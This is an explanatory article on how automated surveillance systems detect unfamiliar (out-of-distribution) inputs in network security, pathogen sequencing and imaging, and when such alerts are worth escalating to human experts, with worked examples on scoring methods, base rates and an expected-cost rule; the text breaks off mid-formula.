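# When automated surveillance should pass unfamiliar alerts to human experts

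## What is an out-of-distribution alert in automated surveillance?

Automated surveillance is the continuous monitoring of data by software that looks for signs of a threat. Public-health laboratories use it on genetic sequences from patients or sewage, companies use it on their network traffic, and some schools use it to look for guns in camera images. The system's detector is usually a machine-learning model trained on past examples of ordinary data and known threats. Eventually the detector receives an input that resembles none of those examples, such as a virus missing from the reference database or a new kind of network attack. When the system registers such an input, it raises an out-of-distribution (OOD) alert. The alert means only that the input is unfamiliar. The input may be a serious threat or a harmless piece of new software, and finding out which often takes a human expert.

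### From data to decision

Suppose a computer in a company's accounts department connects to an outside server at three in the morning and sends two gigabytes of data. Monitoring software reduces the connection to a flow record, a row of numbers that gives its duration, the number and size of its packets, and the intervals between them. The detector converts the row into a single score, and the system compares the score with a threshold, the cut-off that determines how it treats the event. It may dismiss the event, leaving it in a log that perhaps nobody will read. It may act on its own, for instance by cutting the computer off from the network. Or it may escalate the event by passing it to a human expert for a decision.

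Many systems compute separate scores for how closely an input resembles a known attack and how closely it resembles anything in the training data. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes the simplest version of a pipeline based on familiarity. A scoring function *g* gives each input *x* a number *g(x)*, which is higher for more familiar inputs. If *g(x)* is above a threshold λ, the model classifies the input itself. Otherwise, an expert examines it. In the paper's example, a model has learned from brain scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, so a scan showing another disease should score below λ and go to a doctor. Raising λ sends more cases to the expert. A high enough λ sends all of them, which is safe but leaves the model no cases to classify. How to compute *g* and how to set λ given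 the consequences of each kind of error are separate problems.

### Unfamiliar, rare and dangerous

In-distribution data resemble the data the detector was trained on. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, defines this formally by treating the training data as draws from a probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution, which can differ in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the labels still apply, as when a laboratory sequences a known influenza strain on a new, noisier machine. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the detector has no label for, such as a virus from a family absent from the training data.

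Most OOD research aims to detect semantic shift, since a good classifier should recognise influenza whichever machine analysed the sample. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions in high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training data. Under this stricter standard, every sample could raise an alert when the laboratory changes its machine.

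An event is unfamiliar if it differs from what was in the training data, which is not the same as being rare. A company's year-end backup runs only once a year, but it is in-distribution if the training data included one. When a software update reaches every computer overnight, the traffic it produces is common from the first hour but may still be unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, noting that an outlier can come from a sparse region of the training distribution, without any shift.

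Danger is a third property, which neither resemblance nor frequency measures. According to Yang and colleagues, anomaly detection researchers tend to regard an odd input as an error, a fraud or an attack, whereas novelty detection researchers value it as something to learn from. A surveillance system has to allow for both possibilities, as a few cases from network security show.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
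|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Staff browse the web as they did throughout the training period | An intruder scans for open ports, in a way the training data contain |
| **Unfamiliar** | A newly installed backup program copies files at night | An intruder uses a family of attack absent from the training data |

The two-gigabyte transfer from the accounts department could belong in either cell of the bottom row. A familiarity score can at best identify an event's row. To choose between the columns in the bottom row, someone has to find out what the event is, using knowledge from outside the training data.

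### Two kinds of alert

An alert can mean that an input matches a known threat, or that it matches nothing well enough to be labeled. An expert can check whether a label fits, but when there is no label, the expert has only the event itself and must first work out what kind of event it is.

Some classifiers can give fairly detailed answers of that second kind. *Inferring taxonomic placement from DNA barcoding allowing discovery of new taxa* (2022) presents BayesANT, a program that identifies organisms from a short stretch of DNA. It computes a probability for every branch of the tree of life in its database and for branches missing from it, so it can report "a new genus within this known family". The program comes from biodiversity research, not pathogen surveillance, but an expert facing an unknown sequence would clearly benefit from knowing its family.

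A system that can withhold an answer may look worse on a benchmark. *TaxDistill* (2026) presents a method for correcting the labels that other programs assign to sequences from mixed samples, which changes some of their confident errors to "unassigned". On a few datasets this slightly lowered the F1 score, a common measure that combines how many labels are right with how many of the true cases the method finds. *TaxDistill* argues that the trade is justified because, in clinical use, avoiding a wrong identification often matters much more than forcing a prediction.

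In running systems, the two kinds of alert can be hard to tell apart. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) tested a classifier for injection attacks, in which an attacker inserts commands into the input of a website. The test included a class of attack that was absent from the models' training data. The developers expected the classifier to assign most of these requests to a state called NAT, but it assigned some to the states ATT and UNC because they contained special characters also found in the attacks used for training. Such an alert is still useful to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks, because it points to an attack even when the class is wrong.

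### When an unfamiliar input raises no alert

A system can fail by giving an unfamiliar input a confident label and raising no OOD alert. Li and colleagues explain how this can happen. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes both from aeroplanes. If a picture of an aeroplane happens to contain the features that distinguish dogs from cats, the model labels it a dog, and its confidence score may be high enough to hide the error.

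Some detectors cannot withhold a label. Those in *Jev-IDS* (2026) had to label every network connection as either normal traffic or one of four broad kinds of attack. Of the 1,126 attacks in the test set, 300 were of types absent from the training data. At best, the detectors could assign those 300 to the right broad category, and at worst they would label them normal.

Programs that classify sequences make the same mistake. *Taxator-tk* (2014) reports a test on sequences whose genus was missing from the reference data, so any genus or species assigned to them had to be wrong. Most of the material stayed unassigned or received only a coarse label such as "bacteria", as it should. About 2% received a specific genus or species, and these wrong results look the most informative to someone reading the output.

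Network detectors can miss most attacks of a kind absent from their training data. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four kinds of detector on recorded traffic containing six families of attack, and set each threshold so that about 1% of harmless connections would trigger an alert. All four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families they had seen. Zaro then removed one family at a time from the training data, retrained the detectors and tested them on the missing family, and they classified many of its attacks as harmless. Average detection fell to 76% for a random forest and 40% for XGBoost, both of which combine many decision trees, and to 26% and 23% for two neural networks.

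Zaro points out that the near-perfect scores on known attacks are inflated because connections from the same attack session appear in both the training and the test data. But the drop is too large for this overlap to explain, and it recurred on a second dataset. Models trained only on harmless traffic, whose training could not bias them toward known attacks, did not close the gap either. The size of the problem depends on the attack. Zaro cites earlier work by Sarhan and colleagues in which detectors caught most unseen classes but failed on those whose features differed markedly from the attacks in training.

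An overall performance score can completely hide the failure. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) also withheld attack families from training. Detection of those families fell to zero, but the F1 score, weighted by class size, stayed above 0.998 because harmless traffic dominates the average and the detectors handled it well.

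### Names for the errors

A false alarm is a harmless case that the system treats as a threat. A missed threat is a harmful case that it dismisses or never flags. A missed novelty is an OOD input that the detector mistakes for a familiar one. Missed threats and missed novelties often coincide, as in Zaro's experiment, but not always. If the detector mistakes the new backup program for ordinary file copying, it has missed a novelty but not a threat, because the program is harmless. If it misidentifies a new virus as a related dangerous one, the expert still receives an alert, but with the wrong virus name.

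An OOD alert about the backup program is harder to classify. The program really was unfamiliar, so the detector worked as designed, but there was no hazard. Such a case is a benign positive. It takes as much of the expert's time as a detector's mistake would, but retraining the detector to ignore unfamiliar things would be the wrong remedy.

"False positive" has conflicting meanings in the OOD literature. In security and medicine, it means a false alarm. Many OOD papers, however, treat familiar, in-distribution data as the positive class. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, explicitly follows this convention, and Vishwakarma and colleagues define a false positive as an OOD point that the system classifies as in-distribution, which is a missed novelty rather than a false alarm. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, instead treats OOD as the positive class, so readers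 have to check which convention each paper uses.

These papers constantly report the false positive rate at 95% (FPR@95), which is the rate of missed novelties. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. Li and colleagues found an average above 60% for common confidence-based scores on 14 image models, and Vishwakarma and colleagues give a range of 60 to 96% for the OpenOOD benchmark. These detectors therefore accept most unfamiliar images, but a reader who mistook the figures for false-alarm rates would conclude that they flag too many familiar ones.

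The detector rejects 5% of familiar inputs at this setting, so a system that monitors a million familiar events a day would raise 50,000 alerts about them.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when threats are rare. Suppose a detector monitors one million events a day, of which 10 are threats. That share, 1 in 100,000, is the base rate. The detector catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else.

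| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| All events | about 1,010 | about 998,990 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a given alert is real is 9.9 divided by 1,010, or about 1%. If the detector caught all ten threats, the share would still be about 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would increase it to 9%, because the system would then produce only about 110 alerts a day.

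Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security using a hypothetical site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits what an intrusion detector can do. He acknowledged that the probabilities were assumptions, but the result depends only on harmless events vastly outnumbering attacks. Operators then face the dilemma described in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, where acting on every alert is expensive and ignoring the alerts makes the detector useless.

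A smaller share of alerts is real when the threats are unfamiliar, because the 99% detection rate no longer holds. If all ten threats in the example were new, the best of Zaro's detectors, which has a 1% false-alarm rate and detects 76% of unseen families, would catch seven or eight of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real.

The same imbalance makes a lack of alerts look more reassuring than it is. Axelsson notes that when intrusions are this rare, an event without an alarm is almost certainly harmless, however poor the detector. In the example, a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% of events correctly but miss every threat.

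## How does a detector recognise a pattern it was not trained on?

A detector has no template for a threat missing from its training data, so it usually measures how well an input fits that data and flags a poor fit. The most common methods calculate the fit from the internal results of an existing classifier, such as one trained to sort network connections by type. Others model the familiar data without using classes. A few ignore familiarity and look for behaviour that threats tend to share.

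### Confidence and energy

A neural-network classifier works in stages. The second-to-last stage produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarise the input. The last stage converts the features into one number per class, called a logit, which is higher the better the input matches that class. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(f_k) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

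The simplest familiarity score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It relies on the assumption that a classifier will spread its probability over several classes when an input belongs to none of them. The energy score uses the sum in the denominator instead:

energy score = log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

Strictly, this score is the negative of the energy, so it is higher for familiar inputs. It is high if at least one logit is high, and low if the input matches no class well.

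Suppose a classifier has three labels, "web browsing", "file backup" and "port scan", and produces the following (invented) logits for four connections.

| Connection | Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: ordinary browsing | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 9.0 |
| Familiar: a large download that looks like a backup | 7, 7, 1 | 0.499 | 7.7 |
| Unfamiliar: an unknown program sends two gigabytes | 4, −3, −4 | 0.999 | 4.0 |
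| Unfamiliar: a new attack that imitates browsing | 10, 3, 1 | 0.999 | 10.0 |

For ordinary browsing, the exponentials of the logits are about 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 8,113. The first is 99.9% of the total, and the logarithm of the total is 9.0. For the unknown program, the exponentials are only 54.6, 0.05 and 0.02, but the first is still 99.9% of the total. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which are the same in both rows. The classifier therefore assigns the same confidence to both, although the unknown program matches "web browsing" much less well.

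An energy threshold of 6 would flag the unknown program and accept both familiar connections. Any MSP threshold that flagged the program would also flag ordinary browsing, and a threshold of 0.9 would flag only the familiar download. Neither score flags the attack that imitates browsing, because its logits are as high as those of real browsing.

Energy does better than MSP on some classifiers and worse on others. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 scores on classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They report the AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On images that were fairly easy to recognise as unfamiliar, energy beat MSP by 89% to 85% with ResNet-50, an older image model. With ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer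 design, MSP beat energy by 86% to 79%.

### Distance from the training data

Other scores skip the logits and compare an input's features with those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance first needs the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score for an input with features z is

s(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

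This score is the squared distance from an input to the nearest class average, measured in units of the data's own spread and negated so that closer inputs score higher. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. An input that is 5 units from the average on only the first feature has a squared distance of 25. If it is 5 units away on only the second, the squared distance is 1, because familiar inputs often vary that much.

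The Mahalanobis distance works best if each class forms a single, roughly oval cloud. The nearest-neighbour score drops that assumption. It keeps the features of the training examples and takes the distance from the new input to the k-th closest of them:

s(x) = −‖z − z₍k₎‖

Measuring the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest training example instead of the nearest prevents one stray example from making everything around it look familiar. Storing the examples takes up memory and slows the detector down. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the OpenOOD benchmark, warns that it also exposes the system to privacy attacks, which matters if the examples come from patients or a company's internal traffic.

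No score is best in every setting. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour score did very well on small image collections but had no clear advantage on large ones. The choice of classifier can matter more than the formula. Shin and Kim tested ASH, a method that simplifies the features before computing an energy score, on easy unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 96% with ResNet-50 but 52% with ViT-B/16. An operator who takes the top method from a published ranking and uses it with a different model may get results close to chance.

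### Anomaly scores without classes

Many organisations have plenty of ordinary data but no labels to train a classifier with. They can use anomaly detectors, which treat all the ordinary data as one class. *OpenOOD* includes several types. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point, then scores each input by its distance from that point. Reconstruction methods train a network to reproduce familiar inputs, on the assumption that it will reproduce unfamiliar ones badly. If r(x) is the network's copy of x, the simplest such score is the squared error ‖x − r(x)‖².

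These methods come partly from factory inspection, where "normal" is a narrow category. The inspection benchmark in OpenOOD has 15 categories, and the detector learns each one separately from images without defects. A company's network traffic is far more varied. In Zaro's experiment with withheld attack families, models trained only on harmless traffic did no better overall than classifiers trained on known attacks.

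A third approach estimates the probability density p(x) of the familiar data and flags inputs where it is low. Li and colleagues show that this can fail even when the estimate is perfect. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same distribution centred on 2. The detector must treat 2 and −2 alike because the density of familiar data is the same at both values. But a value of 2 is about 7 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while a value of −2 is about 400 times less likely. The detector cannot learn this difference from familiar data alone, because the difference depends on where the unfamiliar data lie.

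Density also changes with the units of measurement. Recording the duration of connections on a logarithmic scale instead of in seconds can change which ones look improbable.

### Signs and growth

A detector can also look for a specific property that threats are likely to have. A program that encrypts thousands of files within a minute is suspicious even if nobody has seen it before, and so is a genetic sequence that joins pieces of two organisms that do not normally exchange genes. Someone who understands the subject must describe the property, but the detector does not need a list of known threats.

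A detector can also look for abnormal growth. Suppose a sequence in sewage makes up 2 of every million fragments in the first week, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. On a logarithmic scale these points form a straight line, with a doubling time of one week. A second sequence stays at 500 per million. In week five it is still about 16 times as common as the first, but only the first is spreading. A growth detector can flag the first sequence without knowing what it is, even if no single sample looks odd.

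Both methods rely on an assumption about how threats behave rather than on resemblance to the training data, so they miss threats that behave differently. Growth detection misses an intruder who copies a few files a day, for example, because that activity doesn't grow. The methods can also flag harmless activity that fits the assumption, such as a backup program that encrypts its files or a software update that reaches every computer overnight. Growth detection also needs several observations, so it cannot judge the first case. Pathogen surveillance can use both methods on the same sequencing data.

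### Setting the threshold on familiar data

Before a system goes into use, its developers have plenty of familiar data but cannot collect examples of every unfamiliar input it will receive. They therefore usually take familiar examples that were kept out of training and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. This rule fixes the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, but it does not control the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses.

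Vishwakarma and colleagues use an example in which the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and those of unfamiliar inputs have mean 0 and the same spread. The 95% rule puts the threshold at about 2.36, and only 1% of unfamiliar inputs pass. If a different kind of unfamiliar input then appears, with scores centred on 3, the threshold stays where it is because the familiar data have not changed, and 74% of the new inputs pass. To reduce that to 5%, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 4.64, which would also send 74% of familiar inputs to the expert.

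Flagging 5% of familiar events often creates too many alerts for a surveillance system. If the operator of a busy network wants 99.9% of familiar events to pass, the threshold in this example drops to 0.91. The detector then misses 18% of the first kind of unfamiliar input and 98% of the second. Benchmark results at the 95% setting are likely to overstate how well a detector performs when it has to run with fewer alerts.

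Vishwakarma and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold after deployment, using experts' verdicts on escalated cases. This limits the errors caused by a badly placed threshold, but no threshold can fully separate familiar from unfamiliar patterns if their scores overlap.

### Near and far

Researchers call an unfamiliar input near-OOD if it resembles the training data and far-OOD if it is very different. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. *OpenOOD* pairs it with pictures of other objects as near-OOD data, and with handwritten digits and textures as some of the far-OOD data. A new strain of a known virus would be near-OOD for a sequence classifier, and a virus from an unknown family would be far-OOD.

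ImageNet-1K's classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not separate near-OOD from far-OOD test collections by subject. They instead sorted the collections by how difficult they were for detectors, so near-OOD images are harder to detect on that benchmark partly by definition.

Shin and Kim found that far-OOD images mostly fail to activate the features characteristic of the class the model assigns them to. Near-OOD images activate those features almost as strongly as real members of the class do, which makes them harder to detect with general measures of oddness. Their remedy, PLUS, picks out the 16 feature directions most active in each class and measures whether an input has an unusual combination of values along them. They added this signal to 18 existing scores on seven image models, and near-OOD AUROC improved in all 126 combinations. The gains were modest. With MSP on ViT-B/16,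 for example, AUROC rose from 74% to 78%.

In network security, a new attack's distance from known ones can have the opposite effect. A classifier trained on known attacks detects new ones by their resemblance to those, so it should do best on attacks similar to those it has seen. This fits the earlier work by Sarhan and colleagues, in which detectors missed the attacks that differed most from those in training. A familiarity score should have less trouble with such attacks, provided they also differ from harmless traffic. Both methods have trouble with attacks that closely imitate harmless traffic.

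The four detectors in Zaro's experiment scored how closely an input resembled known attacks, so their miss rates for new attack families are not directly comparable with results from familiarity scores on image benchmarks.

### Have the benchmark figures improved?

The two missed-novelty rates that papers often quote from OpenOOD are out of date, because they refer to the benchmark's 2022 version and researchers have since built better models and harder tests. Vishwakarma and colleagues give a range of 60 to 96%. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports 32 to 91% when the familiar data come from CIFAR-10.

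*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the hardest tests. It uses mislabelled photographs from ImageNet-1K that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. Because these images come from the same source as the familiar ones, a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. The team tried 21 scores on eight image classifiers. At the 95% setting, the best combination of score and classifier missed 64% of the unfamiliar images. When they also tested models that match pictures to text, no combination missed fewer than 51%.

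The same paper shows that the missed-novelty rate depends heavily on the test images. For one strong model, the lowest rate was 3.8 times as high on the new images as on NINCO, an older near-OOD collection, which implies roughly 20% on NINCO, far below the old range. But the model had also trained on a larger set of images with many more classes, so some of the NINCO images may have been fairly familiar to it.

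People also found it difficult to judge what is novel. The annotators examined 2,597 doubtful images using reverse image search and a language model's descriptions, but could not settle on a label for 980 of them.

The meaning of FPR@95 has changed between versions of OpenOOD, so comparing their results requires care. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, reversing the convention of the 2022 version. Their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Shin and Kim use this version of the benchmark. On their three main models, catching 95% of near-OOD images with MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours would mean also flagging 66 to 93% of familiar images. For far-OOD images, the figure was 30 to 85%. A surveillance team that used one of these scores to catch nearly all unfamiliar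 inputs would therefore have to review a large part of its ordinary data.

Training the classifier differently may help more than a new scoring formula. *BootOOD* (2025) trains the model with synthetic outliers, and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, it beat all the methods in its comparison that only add a score to a finished classifier. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that special training worked well on small datasets like CIFAR-10 but generally lost its advantage on ImageNet, so a good result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a method will work in a large deployment.

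### New content or a worse image

Covariate shift, such as a dirty lens or poor light, can make a familiar object look unfamiliar. Most benchmarks leave such images out. Zhang and colleagues included them as familiar data, using ImageNet pictures with blur and other corruption, images in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. With MSP it fell from 76% to 61%, so MSP was not much better than guessing at separating new objects from altered pictures of familiar ones.

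Zhang and colleagues consider this a failure, since a person would still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. The classifier often failed to, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 54% when the altered pictures were included. An operator may well want an alert when the model becomes unreliable, but the right response is to clean the lens or retrain the model rather than ask an expert what the new object is.

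A single score is unlikely to show which response is needed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested detectors trained on CIFAR-10 on several kinds of unfamiliar input, including ordinary pictures that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. The scores separated each kind from ordinary data fairly well, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers used the scores to identify the kind of input. A separate check on image quality in a school, or on the sequencing machine in a laboratory, would give the expert information that the familiarity score lacks.

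### Do the scores measure novelty at all?

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not solve these problems, because the scores do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. MSP and energy reflect how sure the classifier is about which familiar label to assign, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure how far the input's features are from those seen in training.

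Researchers tested the two kinds of score separately. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, so a classifier can reasonably have low confidence in any single label. Confidence-based scores barely distinguished these familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 60%. The classifier was as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to no class in the training data, as it was about familiar images, and the scores did no better than chance at telling them apart.

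Li and colleagues trained a model to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The model's features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training data, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%, where 50% is chance.

To see how far any feature-based score could improve, researchers trained a simple classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using their features. Unlike a real detector, this "oracle" was trained on examples of both. It still made errors on the harder collections, which suggests that the features did not contain the necessary information. However, the oracle was linear, and a more flexible classifier might have found differences that it missed.

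Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the difference the detector had to find. When Li and colleagues chose the most useful directions with hindsight, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing what the system will face.

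The most promising reply is to train larger models on more varied data, so that they learn features beyond those needed for one task. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, an image model trained on a very large set of images without labels, beat a conventional classifier in all their out-of-distribution (OOD) comparisons. Li and colleagues accept that scale helps, but the largest DINOv2 model they tested still had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features on a hard near-OOD dataset, and the best available score fell well short of the oracle.

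Another approach is to show the model examples of unfamiliar data during training. Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "other" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. A related method, outlier exposure, trains the model to give low-confidence predictions for a broad set of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but reduced accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by over 10%. By the same logic, training a detector on last year's new attacks would help a security team find this year's only if the two are similar.

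Some researchers combine several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures how much the models still have to learn about the familiar classes. As the training data grow, the models converge and may agree about unfamiliar inputs too. In their small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.

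The evidence on combining scores is mixed. Li and colleagues found that adding a confidence score to a distance score gave no consistent benefit, whereas Shin and Kim improved every score they tried by adding PLUS. These results are compatible, since PLUS uses information about individual classes that the simpler combination lacked. However, a distance score still measures distance rather than novelty, even if its AUROC improves by a few points.

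Faulty tests explain some poor results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the model's training classes as unfamiliar data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 33% to 91%. The paper says this finding complements the objection rather than rebutting it, because it also found a gap between ordinary detectors and one that had access to the unfamiliar data.

The objection is a convincing argument against relying on a familiarity score to catch everything new. The scores are not useless, though, since several exceed 90% AUROC on far-OOD images. Whether a score catches a particular threat depends on whether the model happened to learn features that distinguish it, and nobody can check this before the threat appears.

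## When should an alert go to a human expert?

How a system should respond to an event depends on the detector's score and on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A case is worth sending to an expert if deciding without one would, on average, do more harm than taking up the expert's time.

### The expected-cost rule

The system can dismiss an event, act on it automatically or escalate it. Let q be the probability that the event is harmful, M the cost of missing a threat, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and r the cost of a review. The average costs are then:

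- dismiss: qM, since dismissal is a mistake only if the event is harmful
- act: (1 − q)F, since action is a mistake only if the event is harmless
- escalate: r, if the expert is always right

These formulas assume that acting on a real threat prevents all the harm, and that no harm occurs while the expert is deciding. Escalation is the cheapest option when r is below both qM and (1 − q)F, which means that

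r/M < q < 1 − r/F

Below this band the system should dismiss the event, and above it the system should act.

Suppose a missed intrusion costs a company $1,000,000, shutting down a harmless server costs $10,000, and an analyst's review costs $100. Review is then worth its cost when the probability of an intrusion is between a lower limit of 100/1,000,000, or 0.01%, and an upper limit of 1 − 100/10,000, or 99%.

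| Probability of harm (q) | Dismiss | Act | Escalate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $10 | $10,000 | $100 | Dismiss |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $9,990 | $100 | Escalate |
| 1% | $10,000 | $9,900 | $100 | Escalate |
| 50% | $500,000 | $5,000 | $100 | Escalate |
| 99.5% | $995,000 | $50 | $100 | Act |

The band is wide because a review costs much less than either mistake. At the lower limit, analysts would have to review 10,000 cases to find one threat, which would cost $1,000,000, as much as missing the threat. At the upper limit, they would spend $10,000 reviewing 100 cases to prevent one false alarm.

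In the earlier example of a system with a million events and ten threats a day, a random event has a 0.001% chance of being a threat, so the system should dismiss it. But about 1% of flagged events were real threats, so a flagged event falls well inside the band. Reviewing all 1,010 alerts would cost about $100,000 a day, while dismissing them all or acting on them all would cost about $10 million.

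Without an expert, the system should act when qM exceeds (1 − q)F, that is, when q is above F/(F + M), or about 1%. A review is most valuable at this threshold, because dismissing and acting each cost about $9,900 on average. A review that costs more than that is never worth buying.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) tested a simpler rule that either escalates an alert or closes it. The paper assumed that missing an attack is ten times as bad as escalating a harmless alert, so the rule escalates when q is at least 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. It compared this rule with the usual 50% threshold on UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark of network traffic. With a random forest as the detector, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while needless escalations rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The new rule also used corrected probabilities, so the lower threshold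 may not account for the whole improvement. The test was a simulation that followed the rule exactly, and no analysts took part.

Chowdhury and Tanvir added a safety override that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, even if it falls below the threshold. At a threshold of 9.1%, the override had no effect because all those alerts were already above the threshold. A useful override would have to cover alerts just below the threshold in use.

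### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose the reviewer dismisses a real threat with probability a and confirms a false alarm with probability b. The average cost of escalation is then

r + qaM + (1 − q)bF

Comparing this with the costs of dismissing and acting gives the new limits:

(r + bF) / [(1 − a)M + bF] < q < [(1 − b)F − r] / [aM + (1 − b)F]

With the same dollar amounts as before, the band narrows quickly.

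| Real threats the reviewer dismisses (a) | False alarms the reviewer confirms (b) | Escalate when q is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.01% and 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.02% and 49% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.07% and 8.6% |
| 30% | 5% | 0.09% and 3.0% |

The upper limit falls most because a missed threat costs much more than a false alarm. If q is 50% and the reviewer dismisses 10% of real threats, those mistakes cost an average of $50,000 per case, compared with $5,000 for acting at once. The system should not wait for an expert to agree before it acts, but an expert can still examine the event afterward.

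The lower limit matters for new threats. If all the day's threats were new, about 0.08% of the alerts from the best of Zaro's detectors in the first section would be real. A perfect reviewer should clearly examine those alerts, but they are barely worth the time of a reviewer with error rates of 10% and 5%.

Review is worthwhile for some value of q only if

r < (1 − a − b) × FM/(F + M)

If a reviewer guesses, a and b add up to 1, so the right-hand side is zero and even a free review saves nothing. The calculation also uses the same a and b for every case. Reviewers probably miss more unfamiliar threats than familiar ones, so an average error rate would make the band too wide for OOD inputs.

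### Why unfamiliar inputs strain the rule

The rule needs a reliable estimate of q, which is hard to get for an input unlike the training data. A detector's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the events it gives a 1% chance of being harmful are in fact harmful. Developers can check this only on past events, and the result may not hold for a new kind of event.

The three-label classifier from the previous section, for example, gives both ordinary browsing and the unknown program a 0.03% probability of being a port scan. A system that used that number as q would treat the two connections alike.

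It is hard to get a better estimate of q from past cases. If n similar events have all turned out to be harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on q is about 3/n. Showing that q is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless examples, and a new kind of event has no past examples at all.

One response is to estimate a range for q and escalate the case if any part of the range falls inside the band. This adds caution where it is needed, because events with little evidence get wide ranges. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) applies a similar principle to payment fraud, where the decision to automate depends on both the score and the evidence from audits, and analysts keep cases without enough evidence. However, it is difficult to produce a range that reflects the actual uncertainty. If a developer uses the disagreement between several models, the range may be narrow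 for an unfamiliar input because, as Li and colleagues pointed out, the models can all agree and be wrong.

The system can instead send everything above a chosen level of novelty to an expert, without estimating q. Vishwakarma and colleagues use this pipeline, arguing that in medicine a missed novelty does more damage than an unnecessary review. However, a novelty threshold doesn't account for the stakes, so an odd connection from a lobby printer gets the same treatment as one from the payroll server. It also misses familiar events that the classifier cannot label with confidence.

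Combining the two scores deals with some of these problems. Let u be the probability that an event is unfamiliar, q_k the classifier's estimate of harm if the event is familiar, and q_n the share of past unfamiliar events that were harmful. Then

q = (1 − u)q_k + u·q_n

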